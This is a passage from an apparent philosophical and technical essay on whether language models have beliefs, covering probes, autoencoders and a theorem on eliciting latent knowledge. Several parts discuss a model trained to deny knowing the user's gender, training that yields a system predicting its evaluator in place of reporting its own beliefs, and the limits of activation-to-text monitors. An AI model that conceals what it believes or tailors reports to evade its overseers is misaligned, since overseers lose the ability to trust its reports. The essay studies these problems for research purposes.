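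The accounts are easier to separate when the belief is about the world. Cywiński and colleagues' model gives advice suited to women but denies knowing the user's gender. If one state guides all this advice, disabling it should affect answers about iron, exercise and posture together. If the advice comes from separate habits, it should be possible to disable one without changing the answers that depend on the others.

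Researchers could also ask the model how many years of retirement the user should save for. Women live longer on average, so a model that believes the user is a woman should suggest a larger number, even though the question isn't about health. Another useful test is to remove the training to deflect and ask for the user's sex in a new conversation, where the model has no earlier advice to draw on. A model with the belief should be able to say that the user is a woman, while one with only habits of giving certain advice would have to guess.

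Contrary evidence is less informative here than for addition. An ordinary model already adapts its advice when the prompt gives the user's gender, so this model might do the same whether the new information revised a belief or just overrode a habit.

Even if a model passed all these tests, there would still be one alternative to belief, which the philosopher Michael Bratman calls acceptance. A lawyer, for example, may take it for granted in court that her client is innocent without believing it. A model could similarly accept that the user is a woman for the purpose of giving advice.

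### Are internal methods too fragile?

Friedman and Duede object in *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* that a probe that detects "true" in a model's activations may be detecting acceptance rather than belief. Like a belief, an accepted proposition can guide behaviour in many areas and has to fit reasonably well with others. Philosophers distinguish the two by changing the circumstances, because a belief should respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, while acceptance depends on what is at stake. If beliefs are fragmented, researchers have even more reason to observe a model in many contexts.

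The results of probes, including probes for truth, also depend on the concepts researchers choose. In models that predict moves in the board game Othello, researchers got very different results depending on whether they classified the pieces on the squares as black or white, or as belonging to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent.

Friedman and Duede use an example from neuroscience to show what observing behaviour can add. Some fish produce weak electric fields to find objects in the dark, and adjust them when another fish's field interferes. Researchers had studied this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. They realised only after watching fish catch prey that such broad signals mainly represented communication, and that prey produced narrow ones. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

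The corresponding proposal for language models is to vary the conversation, the instructions and the available tools, and to use "severe" tests, which a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail. Jiayi Geng and colleagues, for instance, asked models whether single-use plastics should be banned and then had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. Both the models' stated opinions and their choices shifted after they debated such issues or read about them. Such shifts are useful to know about whether or not a model has beliefs.

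The objection is convincing against attributing a belief on the basis of a probe alone. It doesn't count against the experiments in the table, which all involve changing something and then checking the model's answers. Slocum and colleagues also met the objection when they tested whether a model was only playing along with a false claim, because they raised the stakes and observed whether the model kept to the claim.

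Behavioural evidence is also limited, because correct answers alone don't reveal which method Haiku used. The attribution graph suggested a method, which gave researchers a reason to look for answers that are off by ten in sums with nothing to carry. Williams and colleagues describe this movement between behavioural and internal evidence as normal in sciences that study mechanisms. Behaviour shows researchers what needs explaining, and the ways a system breaks down help them choose between possible mechanisms. Friedman and Duede accept that internal methods may produce important results, but they expect most of the evidence to come from behaviour.

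### What the impossibility result rules out

A mathematical result seems to threaten the whole project. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, consider developers who want an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things the developers can't observe. They represent the system's beliefs as a causal model, which assigns probabilities to facts about the world. When someone asks about a variable *Y*, such as whether a program is correct, the answer *y* is honest if, for every alternative *y*′,

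Pr_A(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ Pr_A(*Y* = *y*′ | *o*)

Here *o* is what the system observes, and Pr_A gives the probabilities in its own model. So an honest answer is the system's best guess, which may be false.

The proof makes several assumptions:

- The developers and the system divide the world into the same variables, and each question clearly refers to one of them.
- The system isn't mistaken about what it directly observes.
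- Training rewards answers that match an evaluator's best guess.
- Training can produce any system that performs optimally in the training situations, with no preference between one such system and another.

Suppose a human engineer grades a system's judgments of 1,000 programs and makes no mistakes. A system that reports its own best guess and one that predicts what the engineer will say could both score 1,000. They differ only on programs with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find, and training contains no such programs. According to the theorem, if the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong in some other situation, training may produce the system that predicts the evaluator.

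A companion theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes during training. If the engineer wrongly passes 50 of the programs because of a predictable blind spot, an honest system that finds the bugs scores 950, while one that predicts the engineer can still score 1,000. Every fully capable system will then be one that predicts the engineer.

Neither theorem implies that a model has no beliefs or that researchers can't discover them. Friedl and colleagues assume that the system has beliefs and ask whether training will make it report them. By their definition, whether Haiku is honest when it says it carried the 1 depends on whether its own model of the world makes another method more likely. The implicit-belief and tacit-knowledge accounts disagree about whether it does.

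The result also matters for training that rewards behaviour. Two systems that give the same answers may differ internally, so training that bases rewards on those differences could favour the honest one. Friedl and colleagues leave this possibility to future work.

The result does matter for the last experiment in the table. Suppose researchers use attribution graphs to grade Haiku's descriptions of how it adds. Haiku might learn to describe its method, or it might learn to predict what a graph would show, in which case its descriptions would repeat the graphs' errors. Researchers would have to check the descriptions against other evidence, such as the mistakes Haiku makes when adding.

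### Do the tools create what they find?

Steering a model or editing a stored fact can make its behaviour depend on a representation that it didn't rely on before. Similarly, training a model to describe its method may give it a belief that it lacked. Researchers can limit these problems by testing the model before they change it and by running the same procedure with a false description. Damaging part of a model can also mislead them, because the damaged model may do things that the intact one never would.

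Natural language autoencoders raise a similar worry about measurement because their training starts from another model's guesses. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests how much these guesses matter by having Claude supply deliberately false ones for Qwen2.5-7B. After training, 99.3% of the claims in the autoencoder's descriptions were implausible, meaning false of the text Qwen was reading. Yet the autoencoder recovered 68% of the variance in the activations from these descriptions, compared with 70% for one that started from genuine guesses.

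Both versions usually identified the last token correctly, which may have supplied much of the information needed for the reconstruction. The false claims could also have encoded information. Either way, a good reconstruction doesn't show that a description is true. Even in the version that started from sincere guesses, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% in the final stage of training.

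The autoencoder discarded some of what it had been given. When the researchers told Claude to include a love of Carthage in its guesses, fewer than 1% of the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned Carthage after about a quarter of the final stage. These results come from a small model and a small set of documents. The autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 does better, but while 64% of its claims about themes were plausible, only 24% of its claims about details were.

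A description can also be accurate but omit whether a state changed the answer, which is what matters here. Sood's *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed the outcome* examined autoencoders for two small open models. The models answered survey questions with and without an added influence, such as a statement that most people had chosen option C. Sood then used a simple classifier to infer what had happened from the words of each description.

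Sood scored the classifier by how often it would rank a random case of the relevant kind above a random case of the other kind, so guessing scores 0.5. On the survey questions, the classifier scored at least 0.98 at identifying the model's answer, but only about 0.6 at identifying whether the influence had changed it. Probes on the same activations did better, so the descriptions left out information that the activations contained. The classifier used only which words appeared, so it may have missed subtler hints. But adding a true sentence about whether the influence had worked didn't help to rebuild the activation any more than adding its opposite, which suggests that training does little to make the autoencoder include this information.

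Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic nevertheless wants better tools of this kind because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey considers tools that turn activations into text useful for monitoring models but not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. A monitor that is often wrong can still be useful if it directs investigators to something they can check, but they need the result of that check before they can attribute a belief to the model.

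### How much of the dispute is about the word "belief"?

Suppose researchers ran all four experiments on Haiku and got the results the tacit-knowledge account predicts. Someone who follows Stich would conclude that the states behind Haiku's addition are subdoxastic. Someone who follows Stalnaker might still say that Haiku believes it adds by combining a rough total with a last digit, because it behaves in ways that would succeed if this were true. Schwitzgebel would probably say that Haiku is at best somewhere between believing this and not believing it. A further experiment would not settle their disagreement, because all three could agree about every sum Haiku will get right and everything it will say about them, and still differ over what the word "belief" should mean.

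For intellectualists, this is more than a choice of words. They hold that knowing how to add is knowledge of a fact, like knowing that Turin is in Italy. People can use their belief about Turin to plan a trip, and can revise it after looking at a map. If Haiku's supposed belief about adding could do nothing comparable, intellectualists could still call it a belief, but they would lose most of the comparison with factual knowledge that made their theory worth defending.

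Experiments alone also can't settle what an internal state represents. Williams and colleagues distinguish a representation's vehicle, the part of the model that does the representing, from its content, what it represents. Two researchers may agree that a certain feature helps Haiku add but disagree about whether it represents a fact about numbers or a fact about Haiku's method. To resolve this, they need a theory of what gives a state its content, and philosophers have proposed several.

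But experiments can make some answers much more plausible than others. If a state represents how Haiku adds, it should change when the method changes, even if the numbers being added stay the same. Researchers could suppress the rough-total path, find sums that Haiku still gets right in some other way, and look for a state that changes with the method. If they found one, they could alter it and check whether Haiku switched methods.

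Whether such a state exists is an empirical question, whatever we call it. It is also an empirical question whether Haiku can use information about its method for anything besides adding, and whether evidence about the method affects how it adds. If Haiku could warn a user that its answer to 32 + 54 might be ten too high, and a closely related model could not predict this, even someone who follows Stich would have a reason to attribute to Haiku a belief about its method. This would be true even if Haiku still said that it carried the 1.
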